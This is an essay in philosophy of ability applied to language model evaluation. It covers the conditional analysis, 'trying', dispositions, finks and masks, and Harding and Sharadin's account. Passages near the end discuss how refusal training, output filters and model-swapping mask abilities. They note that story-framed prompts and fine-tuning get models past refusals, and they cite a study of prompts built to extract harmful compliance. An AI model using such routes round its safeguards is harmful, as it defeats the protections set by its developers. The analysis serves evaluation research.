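Testers could check this by cutting off a correct sample just before the final answer and having the model write 50 new endings. Nearly all of the endings should be correct if the working leads to the answer, but only about a quarter if the model was guessing among four options. A model could also pass this check by choosing an answer early and then writing working to justify it, so the testers would have to read the steps too. They could also change a number in the problem and in the first line of the working, and see whether the model changes the rest to match.

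UNIFORM fails this condition even when it happens to write a perfect proof, because its output does not depend on the problem. The model that went from 2% to 80% meets the condition if its early solutions contained sound working of this kind. In that case, it could solve the problem before the extra training, but only in Mele's simple sense, because it had no control over which samples would contain the decisive idea.

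## Ability as success if one tried

Kenny's darts player might hit the bull once, but he can't hit it by setting out to do so. Many philosophers think the modal account overlooks this link between what people do and what they try to do. The conditional analysis makes the link central:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

G. E. Moore proposed an early version of this analysis in *Ethics* (1912), with "chose" in place of "tried", to explain the kind of "can" that matters for free will. According to Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, critics pointed out that people do some things without choosing to, and that a conscious choice can spoil a skilled performance. Later defenders therefore preferred "tried", which most of them used in a minimal sense. Someone who tries to open a door, in this sense, does whatever they think will open it if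 outside conditions are right. Trying is then the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate mental event that comes before it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional analysis is arguably a special case of the modal account. Condition C is the situation in which S tries to do A and everything else stays as close as possible to how things are. Someone who has never touched a piano would fail if they tried to play a sonata today, so the twenty years of practice they might have had are irrelevant. Kenny can't draw a red card on request because, if he tried, he might just as easily draw a black one.

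English grammar also gives this view some support. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, argue that when "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" means that he managed to lift it, the sentence also presupposes that he tried. It would be an odd thing to say if the suitcase came up only because its strap had caught on his coat.

### A missed putt and a red sweet

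The philosopher J. L. Austin objected in 1956 that people can fail at something they are able to do. A good golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had tried.

Defenders can reply that the analysis is about specific ability, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept his general ability to hole putts like it. Austin would not have accepted this, because he meant that the golfer could have holed the putt in exactly those conditions.

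Another reply replaces "would" with a proportion. The philosopher Romy Jaster (2020) proposes roughly that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. A golfer who holes 95 of 100 such putts meets this condition even when he misses. This version suits language models better, since a model can solve a problem in 80% of samples and fail in the rest under identical conditions.

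Guessing causes a different problem. Suppose Ann and Tom each have to flip one of two unmarked switches to stop a flood. If they tried, Ann would flip the left one, which works, and Tom would flip the right one, which doesn't. The conditional analysis implies that Ann can stop the flood and Tom can't, though neither knows anything the other doesn't. In a blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to similar verdicts about two people and some miners. He thinks neither person has saving the miners as an option, but both can do something that amounts to saving them. Under the conditional analysis, a model that always guesses "C" would also count as able to answer any question whose answer is C. Testing the model on many questions removes most of this advantage.

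The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer (1968). A man is offered a bowl of sweets but can't bring himself to touch the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, since nothing physically prevents him. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can take a red sweet, but it seems clear that he can't.

An obvious repair is to require that the man also be able to try. Kittle argues that this makes the analysis circular. If trying is just acting, then whether he can try to take one is itself a question about ability, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Moore's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because choosing is a particular kind of action, and a separate theory could explain what it takes to be able to choose.

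In 1967 Roderick Chisholm suggested a weaker condition, that nothing makes it inevitable that the person won't try. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who has unknowingly entered a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone at 1:05 to say she has won a car, which she could claim just by confirming her details. Nobody phones, so claiming the car was never in her power, even though nothing made it inevitable that she wouldn't try. Chisholm's condition would exclude almost nothing for language models, because with untruncated sampling any attempt that fits the length limit has some chance of appearing.

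### Trying something else

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, offer a more flexible repair. On their view, S can do A if there is some action practically available to S such that S would do A if S tried to do that action. The action need not be A itself. People who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake, but they can fall asleep by lying down and listening to something dull.

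Roughly, an action is practically available to a person if they could reasonably decide on it as a way to reach the goal. This explains why a thief can't open a safe by entering a code he has no reason to choose, even though he could press the right keys. Similarly, if the man in the red sweets example is so phobic that he couldn't seriously consider taking one, then taking one isn't practically available to him.

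Kittle changes the example so that the man doesn't know about his phobia. He can think about the sweets and reasonably decide on a red one, but he can't then try to take it. Taking a red sweet is now practically available to him, so the repaired analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. Kittle thinks any such repair faces a dilemma. If the extra condition doesn't capture what it is to be able to try, counterexamples will remain. If it does, it is already a theory of ability, and the "if S tried" part is unnecessary.

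Kearl and Wallace (2024) similarly argue in *Agentive modals and agentive modality* that recent conditional accounts presuppose the ability to perform basic actions, and that the repeated failures of conditional accounts make it unlikely that any will succeed.

How damaging this circularity is depends on what the analysis is for. Mandelkern and colleagues don't claim to define ability without presupposing it. A circular definition can't explain what ability ultimately is, but it can still sort cases correctly if there is an independent way to tell whether someone can try. There is no obvious way to tell in the case of the man and the sweets, but testers of a language model can draw many samples and count the attempts, provided they can recognise an attempt.

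### A conditional analysis for models

Harding and Sharadin build their account of model abilities on this idea. To apply it, testers must first decide what counts as doing the task. For adding two-digit numbers, they could use pairs of such numbers as questions and count an answer as correct if it equals the sum. The definition is then roughly as follows:

A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which its output is reliably correct across questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

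Harding and Sharadin call the "if" condition in their definition "trying", and say that the choice of word doesn't matter. Saying that a model tries in this sense implies nothing about whether it has a will or is conscious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the short version of their definition, that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

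As on the orthodox analysis, failure under one set of background conditions doesn't rule out an ability. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but might fail in poor light. They count even the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, as a background condition. They treat whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and whatever testers vary as part of the conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention.

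Reliability across questions rules out the occasional lucky answer, including UNIFORM's, but not a method that works on the test for the wrong reason. Kevin might always be right because he is sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries in the room happen to be in the worst condition. He might also have memorised which vases are genuine. Harding and Sharadin mention a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset for testing whether models can tell causes from effects.

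The trying clause deals with these cases. If the best explanation of Kevin's answers is that he is sorting vases by condition, he isn't trying to detect forgeries, so his correct answers don't count.

### Testing for an attempt

A good explanation of an output should predict how the output would change in other circumstances. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest a test with two conditions:

1. The output changes when testers change something relevant to the task.
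2. The output stays the same when they change something irrelevant to the task.

They illustrate it with three prompts, to each of which a model replies "57".

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Picking at random |

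The answer to the second prompt fails the first condition, because it should have changed with the sum. The answer to the third fails the second condition, because it shouldn't depend on how someone writes the plus sign. An output can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A model that answers 56 to the original question, 57 when the 23 becomes 24, and 56 again when only the wording changes is trying to add and making a mistake.

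However, a model that multiplies also passes. It answers 782 to the original question, 816 after the change to 24, and 782 again after the change of wording. Testers have to compare adding with specific alternatives and look for questions to which they give different answers. Replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35 leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product to 770. The same approach works when the prompt's writer has already done the sum and hidden the instruction "Write 57" in the prompt. If testers change this to "Write 61", a model that is copying will write 61.

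Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because their definition requires the *best* explanation, and they present the two conditions as only one way to look for it. They also acknowledge that the conditions don't fit some tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text is relevant, so irrelevant changes are hard to find. Where two explanations predict the same behaviour in every case, testers may have to look at the computation inside the model.

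*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability in a way that resembles the second condition. A model's average score must stay significantly above a baseline when the questions and prompts are slightly reworded. This excludes successes that depend on one particular phrase. But the definition doesn't require the model to try, so a model would apparently satisfy it even if every prompt supplied the answer.

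### Discarding what wasn't an attempt

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure for testers:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and prepare many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Collect the model's answer to every question under each set.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard every output that isn't an attempt at the task.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the ability. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

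Suppose a model is given 200 sums and, for 80 of them, writes something other than an attempted answer, such as more sums. It answers 114 of the other 120 correctly. Its ordinary score would be 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Four correct answers in only four attempts would be much weaker evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. One could be equally cautious about the last step, since testers can try only a few of the possible background conditions.

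The procedure also affects comparisons between models. Testers commonly give every model the same prompt, which may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin instead recommend comparing models with each under the conditions in which it does best. The trying clause is supposed to rule out prompts that contain the answers.

Some researchers already separate attempts from successes informally. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues tested prompts designed to make models comply with harmful requests. Zou's team counted a prompt as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt", even if, for example, its instructions for building a bomb would not have worked.

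The distinction also suggests that two common prompting methods work differently. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. According to Harding and Sharadin, these examples work partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another one. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning, instead makes success more likely when the model does try.

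Earlier results fit this fairly well. The example sentences that helped Chinchilla with nested agreement probably got it to attempt the right task. Writing out reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with the problems about people in a line, though its immediate answers were presumably already attempts. But the division is unlikely to be clean, because solved examples can also demonstrate a method, and a request for step-by-step working can indicate to a base model that the text is an exercise. Testers could check this by counting attempts and successes separately under each kind of prompt.

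### Two models with the same score

If a success counts only when the model was trying, the success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

The last term is the probability of success given that the model tries. Now compare two models on a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions attempted | 50 (5%) | 1,000 (100%) |
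| Questions solved | 30 | 30 |
| Score | 3% | 3% |
| Success rate when trying | 60% | 3% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines capability by the probability of success alone, so the two models would be equally capable under its definition if each had a 3% chance of success on every question. Pass@k wouldn't distinguish them either, because both would solve about 95% of the questions given 100 samples per question. On Harding and Sharadin's account, A can do the task under these conditions if 60% is reliable enough, but B can't.

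The same calculation applies to the model that solved a problem in 2% of samples before training and 80% afterwards. If it tried every time before training and nearly always failed, it lacked the ability, unless some other prompt would have made it reliable. But perhaps only 2.5% of its samples were attempts, 80% of them successful, and the rest were unrelated text. That would also give 2%, and training would only have made the model try more often.

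P(try) looks like what Voudouris and colleagues call a propensity, and P(success | try) like what they call a capability. They say that a system's propensities depend on incentives and cues in the situation, which affect what it is "disposed to attempt", while its capabilities show in how its performance varies with the demands of the task. They would not accept a single figure such as 60% as a measure of capability, because it doesn't show how success changes as the questions get harder.

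This matters for model A because it may have attempted only the 50 easiest questions. The conditional analysis concerns what A would do if it tried the other 950, and its record on the 50 may be a poor guide to how it would do on the rest. Suppose testers add a few solved examples to the prompt and A then attempts 900 questions. If it still solves 60% of its attempts, its score will rise to 54%. If it can solve only the original 30, its score will stay at 3% and its success rate on attempted questions will fall to 3.3%. Sample size also matters, since 30 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 74%, and three successes in five attempts with almost any rate.

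*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses repeated attempts at each task to separate lost capability from lost reliability. In its example, a model at first solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts. If it later solves only six tasks, still on every attempt, it has lost capability. If it still solves all nine, but none of them on every attempt, it has lost reliability. Repeated attempts show whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks, but not why. For example, they don't distinguish a task that the model never tries from one that it tries and always fails.

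The product formula also assumes that a model never succeeds without trying. If each question had four options and model A guessed on the 950 it didn't attempt, it would score about 27%, and most of its correct answers would be guesses. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, describes statistical models from educational testing that allow for guessing. In one of them, a student who has all the skills a question requires (addition and subtraction for "3 + 4 − 1", for instance) answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability of a slip like the golfer's missed putt. Any other student answers correctly with probability g, the probability of a lucky guess.

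If a model never tries a task, P(success | try) is undefined. Harding and Sharadin recognise this as Lehrer's problem, and consider a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try some harmful task. They suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' solution, and measuring how available an action is to a model by the total probability of all texts that would count as performing it. This avoids Kittle's charge of circularity, because testers can estimate a probability without deciding what the model is able to do. But testers would need to choose a minimum probability, or every action that a model could perform in text would count as available.

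### Can the procedure excuse every failure?

A tester who counts every wrong answer as a non-attempt will find that every model always succeeds when it tries. For model B, the tester would discard 970 failures and report 30 successes out of 30.

Harding and Sharadin's safeguard is to fix the test for attempts in advance, using two conditions that don't depend on whether the answer is correct. The model that consistently answers 56 to 23 + 34 has made an attempt, so its mistake still counts. The test must also exclude some correct answers, such as a 57 that the model picked at random.

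This defence works well for simple sums but less well for hard problems. A model that is trying to solve a hard problem may give a different wrong answer each time, even when the prompt stays the same. Such answers fail the second condition, which requires the output to stay the same after an irrelevant change. The outputs that pass will come mostly from questions the model answers consistently, which may well be the ones it usually gets right. A test fixed in advance could therefore still discard failures more often than successes. It would also discard nearly everything from the 2% model, including its correct solutions.

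Testers could avoid this by judging the model's working instead of its final answer. They could check whether the working uses the facts of the problem and aims at the quantity asked for. The judges should not know which answers are correct. Failures with other causes need their own category. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* points out that a model may fail an item because the wording is ambiguous or because the scoring program misreads the answer. Testers should not conclude from either kind of failure that the model wasn't trying.

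Whatever test evaluators use, they should report how many outputs they discarded. They can also check the result as with model A, by finding a prompt that makes the model try more often. If the model failed because it wasn't trying, its score should rise.

### Imitating a poor student

Suppose a base model's prompt looks like the homework of a child who forgets to carry, and ends with "27 + 35 =". The most plausible continuation is 52, not 62. A model that writes 52 gets the sum wrong, but it may have correctly predicted the child's answer.

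The two conditions alone may not detect this. If the 27 becomes 28, the imitated child would write 53, so the output changes when it should. The output also stays the same if the prompt says "plus", so the model seems to be trying to add and failing.

Harding and Sharadin's general principle is more helpful. A model isn't trying to do a task if some other action explains its output better. To test whether it is imitating the child, testers could keep the sums but replace the homework with a page from an answer key, a change that matters a great deal for imitation but not for addition. If the model now answers 62, imitation explains the earlier mistake better, and that mistake shouldn't count against its ability to add. If it still writes 52, it probably made the mistake itself rather than imitating the child.

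The same reasoning could go too far by implying that a base model only ever tries to continue text, and never to add, even when it continues an answer key correctly. But continuing text can involve adding. To predict the answer to a sum it has never seen, the model has to work out the sum somehow. The repair by Mandelkern and colleagues allows for this, since the action someone tries can differ from the one they are able to perform. On their approach, a base model could be able to add because it reliably adds when it tries to continue an answer key.

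### Do only agents have abilities?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. A glass can have a disposition to break, but this isn't an ability because a glass isn't an agent. People also have powers that aren't abilities in this sense, such as the power to understand French, since understanding a sentence is not normally an action. If language models aren't agents, they have no abilities in this sense, however well they do on tests.

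Ordinary English uses "able" less strictly. Kittle collects examples of people saying that the human visual system is able to determine colours, that a particle detector will be able to detect the Higgs boson, and that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Harding and Sharadin use such examples to defend applying "able" to models, but Kittle uses them to argue against the conditional analysis. An atmosphere can't try to do anything, so trying can't be part of what "able" means in general.

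Mandelkern and colleagues handle some of these cases by having someone else do the trying. A lift is able to carry 3,000 pounds because it would do so if its operator tried to send up a load of that weight. Kittle objects that this won't work for an asteroid that is able to cause a mass extinction, since there need not be anyone who can do anything with it. It would work for chatbots, because users prompt them. But a user who tries to get a correct sum could succeed by including the answer in the prompt, so this reading doesn't distinguish a model that adds from one that copies.

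Harding and Sharadin can avoid the dispute about English because their account covers only what machine-learning models can do, not every use of "able". They assume that current models are not agents, but say that their account would still apply if this were wrong.

Some philosophers think models may meet more demanding standards of agency. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents (systems that are built around a language model and can plan and act) can have both. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act. For example, a model could represent the numbers in a sum without having anything like an intention to add them.

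If trying required an intention, testers would have to settle whether a model has intentions before they could say that it had tried to add 23 and 34. In the thin sense of trying, they only need to change the numbers and the wording and see how the answer changes. That is enough to distinguish model A from model B, whether or not either is an agent.

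## Ability as a disposition that may be blocked

Many things that can't try to do anything still have powers. A glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard, and a lump of sugar is soluble before it reaches the tea. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A disposition consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions, and the thing can have it without ever showing it. If the glass breaks, the breaking is the manifestation of its fragility.

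Like dispositions, abilities persist when they are not being used. A swimmer who is asleep in bed can still swim. Some philosophers conclude that abilities are a kind of disposition. If so, something may block a person's or model's ability without removing it, so that they fail at a task they are able to do.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The conditional analysis of ability resembles a simple analysis of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if hit. Many philosophers have given up this analysis of dispositions because of three kinds of counterexample.

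In 1994 C. B. Martin described a live wire with a safety device that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire. The wire is live until then, though nobody who touched it would get a shock. Martin's device is a fink, something that removes a disposition just as the conditions for showing it arise. A fink can also work in reverse, by making a dead wire live as soon as someone touches it.

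No device is instantaneous, so a little current would flow before it acted. David Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that this delay often doesn't matter, because many dispositions need time to take effect. An ordinary circuit breaker can't prevent all current, but it can be fast enough to prevent an electrocution.

A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place. Mark Johnston drew attention to such cases in 1992. The usual example is a glass in thick packing. The glass wouldn't break if someone dropped the box, but it is still fragile.

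A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* recounts Lewis's example of a man who hates styrofoam. When he hears the sound of styrofoam being struck, he comes and tears it apart. Any piece near him would break if someone hit it, but styrofoam isn't fragile.

These verdicts assume that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like inside. Lewis defends this with a story about a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. If anything ever hits the glass, the sorcerer will cast a spell that toughens it before it can crack. Until then, it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Things that are exactly alike inside and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, even though it wouldn't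 break if something hit it.

Lewis's own analysis therefore mentions the internal structure. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property that, together with a blow, would make it break as long as the glass kept that property. This deals with the sorcerer, whose spell works by changing the structure. But a glass in packing keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck. The philosopher Sungho Choi proposes adding the absence of finks, masks and mimics to the test conditions. *On Two Recent Defenses* argues that this is circular, because it is hard to list everything that might interfere with fragility without relying on the concept of fragility.

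Evaluators face the same difficulty when they say that a model would solve a problem if nothing interfered. A length limit looks like interference and a gap in the model's mathematical knowledge doesn't, but evaluators already need some idea of what the ability is to distinguish the two.

### Abilities as dispositions to succeed

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara used these cases in the 2000s to revive the idea that abilities depend on trying. Their view goes by the name of the new dispositionalism. They accept that the simple conditional fails for abilities, but point out that it fails for fragility in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fara's formula, which amounts to this:

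An agent is able to do something in particular circumstances if and only if it has a disposition to do that thing when it tries to in those circumstances.

The formula gives a natural account of Austin's golfer, who misses a putt that he is able to hole. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter compares a gust of wind that blows the ball off course to the packing around a glass. The wind masks the golfer's disposition to succeed but doesn't remove it. If he misses when nothing interferes, a new dispositionalist can add that dispositions needn't show every time.

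The new dispositionalists were mainly interested in free will. A dry lump of sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if the laws of nature guarantee that it will stay dry. If abilities are dispositions, people could likewise be able to act differently from how they do, even if it was already certain that they wouldn't.

Vihvelin also distinguishes narrow from wide abilities. A person's narrow abilities depend only on their internal make-up, so an exact duplicate would have the same ones in any surroundings. Wide abilities depend on the surroundings as well. A pianist whose piano is locked still has the narrow ability to play but lacks the wide one.

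This is close to the distinction between general and specific ability, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) points out a difference. People who get drunk lose the narrow ability to do a handstand, because alcohol changes their internal state, but they keep the general ability.

If we identify a model with its weights, two copies have the same narrow abilities even if only one runs behind a filter. The weights also stay the same between conversations, so a model has no obvious counterpart to being drunk. Narrow and general ability are therefore nearly the same for models.

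### When someone can't start

Randolph Clarke objects that a blocked person may be unable to act in the ordinary sense. Suppose I have a capacity to act, but something would stop me if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. Then, he says, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". A new dispositionalist can reply that the person lacks only the specific ability. This is fair, but Clarke and others think free will may require specific abilities. Similarly, a customer who needs an answer from a model behind a filter needs the model to have the specific ability to give it.

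Vetter and Jaster argue that Fara's formula also faces the older problem of people who can't try, such as the man who couldn't bring himself to touch a red sweet. Their example is Betty, who is in a coma and can't raise her arm. She could try only if she were awake, so if she tried, she would presumably succeed. She therefore seems to have the disposition in Fara's formula.

Fara denies that she has it, because in his view nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because it can't drop. Clarke finds this implausible, since salt sealed in an unbreakable container is still soluble. The argument about the sorcerer's glass supports Clarke, because the container doesn't change the salt itself.

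Vihvelin answers that a coma could affect Betty in two ways. It might damage whatever connects trying with movement, in which case she has lost the disposition. Or it might leave that connection intact and only prevent her from trying. Vihvelin says that whether we should call Betty able in the second case depends on the context. She has one of the relevant dispositions but lacks others, such as those she would need to choose for reasons.

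Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. They imagine a coma that prevents Betty from having any mental states but preserves every mechanism that would lead from one mental state to another. All her dispositions for adding 279 and 315 in her head are intact, but there is a good sense in which she can't do the sum. They conclude that ability, in at least one important sense, requires being able to start the action.

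This requirement suits people better than language models. A file of weights on a disk is rather like Betty, since it contains whatever is needed for the sum but does nothing. Most people would still say the model can add, because they expect a user to start it.

### Records, poems and helicopters

Dispositions and abilities also differ in how much reliability they require. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds but almost always ran slower when he tried. He had the ability to run that fast, but hardly a disposition to do so when he tried. They also cite Kenny's remark that a single performance may be enough to show that someone can push his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

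Kenny didn't think that one bullseye shows an ability to hit the bull. A bullseye differs from wheeling a passenger across Niagara, presumably because a hopeless player can hit the bull by luck but nobody makes that crossing by luck. A model that solves a hard problem in 2% of samples is hardly disposed to solve it. But if its rare solutions contain a long and correct argument, they are more like the crossing than the bullseye, because luck is less likely to explain them.

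An alternative that goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle leaves out trying. On this view, people have an ability if they are disposed to do the thing well whenever they do it. Vetter and Jaster object that this makes some abilities too easy to have. If Bolt ran 100 metres in five seconds, he would have done so successfully, so the view implies that he is able to. It also implies that UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, is able to prove any theorem, since any proof it wrote would be a successful one.

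Vetter questions whether trying is what triggers abilities. Cyclists make dozens of small movements to keep their balance without trying to make any of them. A poet may struggle for days to write a poem, and then one comes to her while she is doing the dishes. Fara answers that people can try indirectly, by doing something else that helps. Vetter replies that this sense of trying is too broad, because someone who can't jump three metres high can still do something that helps, such as getting on a trampoline.

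She adds that one successful way of trying isn't enough for a disposition. A bridge would break if someone dropped a helicopter on it, but this doesn't make it disposed to break under stress.

Vetter's examples of action without trying are less of a problem for models, because trying in the thin sense needn't be a separate event before the output. The bridge example is more troublesome. Suppose a model reliably solves a kind of problem with one odd prompt and fails with hundreds of ordinary ones. Harding and Sharadin would count it as able, since they require success under only one set of background conditions. But it has no general disposition to succeed when it tries. Fara could say that it is able to solve the problems in circumstances C, where C includes the odd prompt. Users who don't know the prompt would get little benefit from this ability.

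Vetter suspects that the mistake is to tie abilities to anything else, whether a prior attempt or a standard of success. She allows that "ability" may instead have several overlapping meanings. If so, an account that fits piano playing may not fit free choice, and it may not fit language models either.

### Filters, swapped models and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful text a model writes before the user sees it. In their view, the model keeps its general ability to write such texts, and the filter masks it. The combined system lacks the ability, much as a well-packed box is not fragile even though the glass inside is.

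The comparison is inexact because a glass in packing doesn't break, whereas a model behind an output filter may write the whole text before the filter deletes it. The model has then exercised the ability where the user can't see it. A filter that interrupts the model after a few words is more like the packing, because it stops the process partway. If a filter instead blocks the request before it reaches the model, the conditions for showing the ability never arise, as with a glass on a shelf that nobody can reach.

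Finks are harder to find, because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. But suppose an operator switches a chatbot to a weaker model whenever a request concerns dangerous chemistry. The operator resembles the sorcerer, since the chatbot loses its ability just when someone tries to use it. Neither model has changed, however, so only the service has lost a disposition. One could equally say that the service never had it, because switching models is part of how the service works.

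A prompt that explains an unfamiliar method and then sets a problem may resemble the reverse fink, which makes a dead wire live. The model's success doesn't show that it could have solved the problem before it read the explanation.

Memorised answers are mimics, since they produce the behaviour typical of an ability in a model that may lack it. They differ from the man who hates styrofoam in that he is outside the styrofoam, while they are in the model's weights. A user who hides the answer in the prompt is more like him, because the user is also outside the model.

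Lewis excludes the styrofoam by requiring that a fragile thing break through a direct and standard process. It is unclear what the standard process would be for a model, so the range of cases the model's method covers seems a better guide to whether it has the ability.

A mimic can also be as useful as the ability it imitates. Harding and Sharadin point out that an auctioneer could reasonably employ Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries, if Kevin will only ever see vases from that collection. Kevin has an ability to detect forgeries in that auction house but not in general.

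### Can the obstacle be internal?

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. This changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate filter that someone could remove. Whether the model can still do what it refuses to do depends partly on whether a thing's own make-up can mask or fink its dispositions, which philosophers dispute.

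Clarke argued in 2008 that something internal to a person can block their ability. He imagines a strong man who acquires an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, he has the same muscles as other strong people, so it seems right to call him strong. If an external device had the same effect, we would say without hesitation that it finked his strength. Clarke also recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he was able to score but his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability.

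Choi replies that such reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide forms on its surface and protects it. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust and the oxide masks the disposition. A healthy bird would likewise be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask that disposition. Choi concludes that a thing lacks a disposition if its own make-up prevents the behaviour, so internal finks and masks don't exist.

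Handfield and Bird take a similar view of rule-following in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Some philosophers say that someone who has learned to add but makes mistakes with very long numbers still has a disposition to follow the rule, which other features of the person mask. Handfield and Bird answer that some of these features are fairly permanent and internal to the person, so they can't count as masks. The same objection threatens the claim that people's grammar covers sentences nested too deeply for them to follow. Miller and Chomsky could reply that pencil and paper remove the memory limit without changing the person, so the obstacle isn't permanent.

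On the other side, Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks, and holds that typical dispositions are internal to the things that have them, should also accept internal finks and masks. One of her examples is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. The skin is part of the berry and would protect someone who swallowed the berry whole, but most of us would still call it poisonous.

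Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, offers a way to tell plausible cases from absurd ones. He argues that "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a property until we specify the circumstances. A metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin, but not when dropped in a kitchen. Likewise, the bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres, but not in ordinary air.

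Dispositions also differ in how often they must manifest. An irritable man may lose his temper only half the times he is provoked. If a bird must fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances, unless falling in 10% of cases or fewer is enough. In football, both thresholds can be low. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would score on 30% of similar runs with the ball, and as disposed to drop it if he would do so on 20%. He can have both dispositions, and one may mask the other on a given run.

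Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded request in 98% of samples but complies in 60% when the same request is part of a story. On Kittle's approach, the model is disposed to refuse the plain request and to comply with the story. Clarke could add that the model is also able to comply with the plain request, but that its disposition to refuse masks this ability. Choi would deny that, but he can accept everything else because the two prompts are different circumstances. The two sides can therefore agree about what the model will do, as long as some wording still gets it to comply.

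Harding and Sharadin think that refusal training usually leaves abilities in place. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large shifts in the model's output. Further fine-tuning easily reverses it, and some prompts get around it. These prompts are the best evidence, because the model does what it supposedly couldn't do without any change to its weights. A small change in the weights could still destroy an ability, and fine-tuning may teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones.

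They conclude that refusal training makes the model try less often without making it less successful when it does try. If so, "mask" may be the wrong word. Refusal masks a disposition to answer when asked, but not a disposition to succeed when trying, because a model that refuses hasn't tried. In that respect, a refusing model is more like Betty than like a glass in packing.

### Refusal that never fails

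Harding and Sharadin imagine an extreme case, a model that no prompt can get to try a harmful task. They think we would want to say that training has removed the model's ability, although it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They are not sure this conditional has a definite truth value, because they use "try" in such a thin sense.

On Fara's view, the model no longer has the ability, since nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. Clarke's objection about the salt is weaker here, because the same salt would dissolve outside its container, while every copy of this model's weights also refuses. Choi would also say that the ability is gone, because the obstacle is internal and always works. Someone who accepts internal masks can say that the model still has the ability, and Vihvelin could say that the answer depends on the context.

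Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, consider masks that make it impossible for a disposition to show. They raise these masks as a problem for the theory that whatever something has a disposition for is possible, since a masked thing could have a disposition for something that can't happen. It would be equally odd to say that a model can write a text that it couldn't possibly write.

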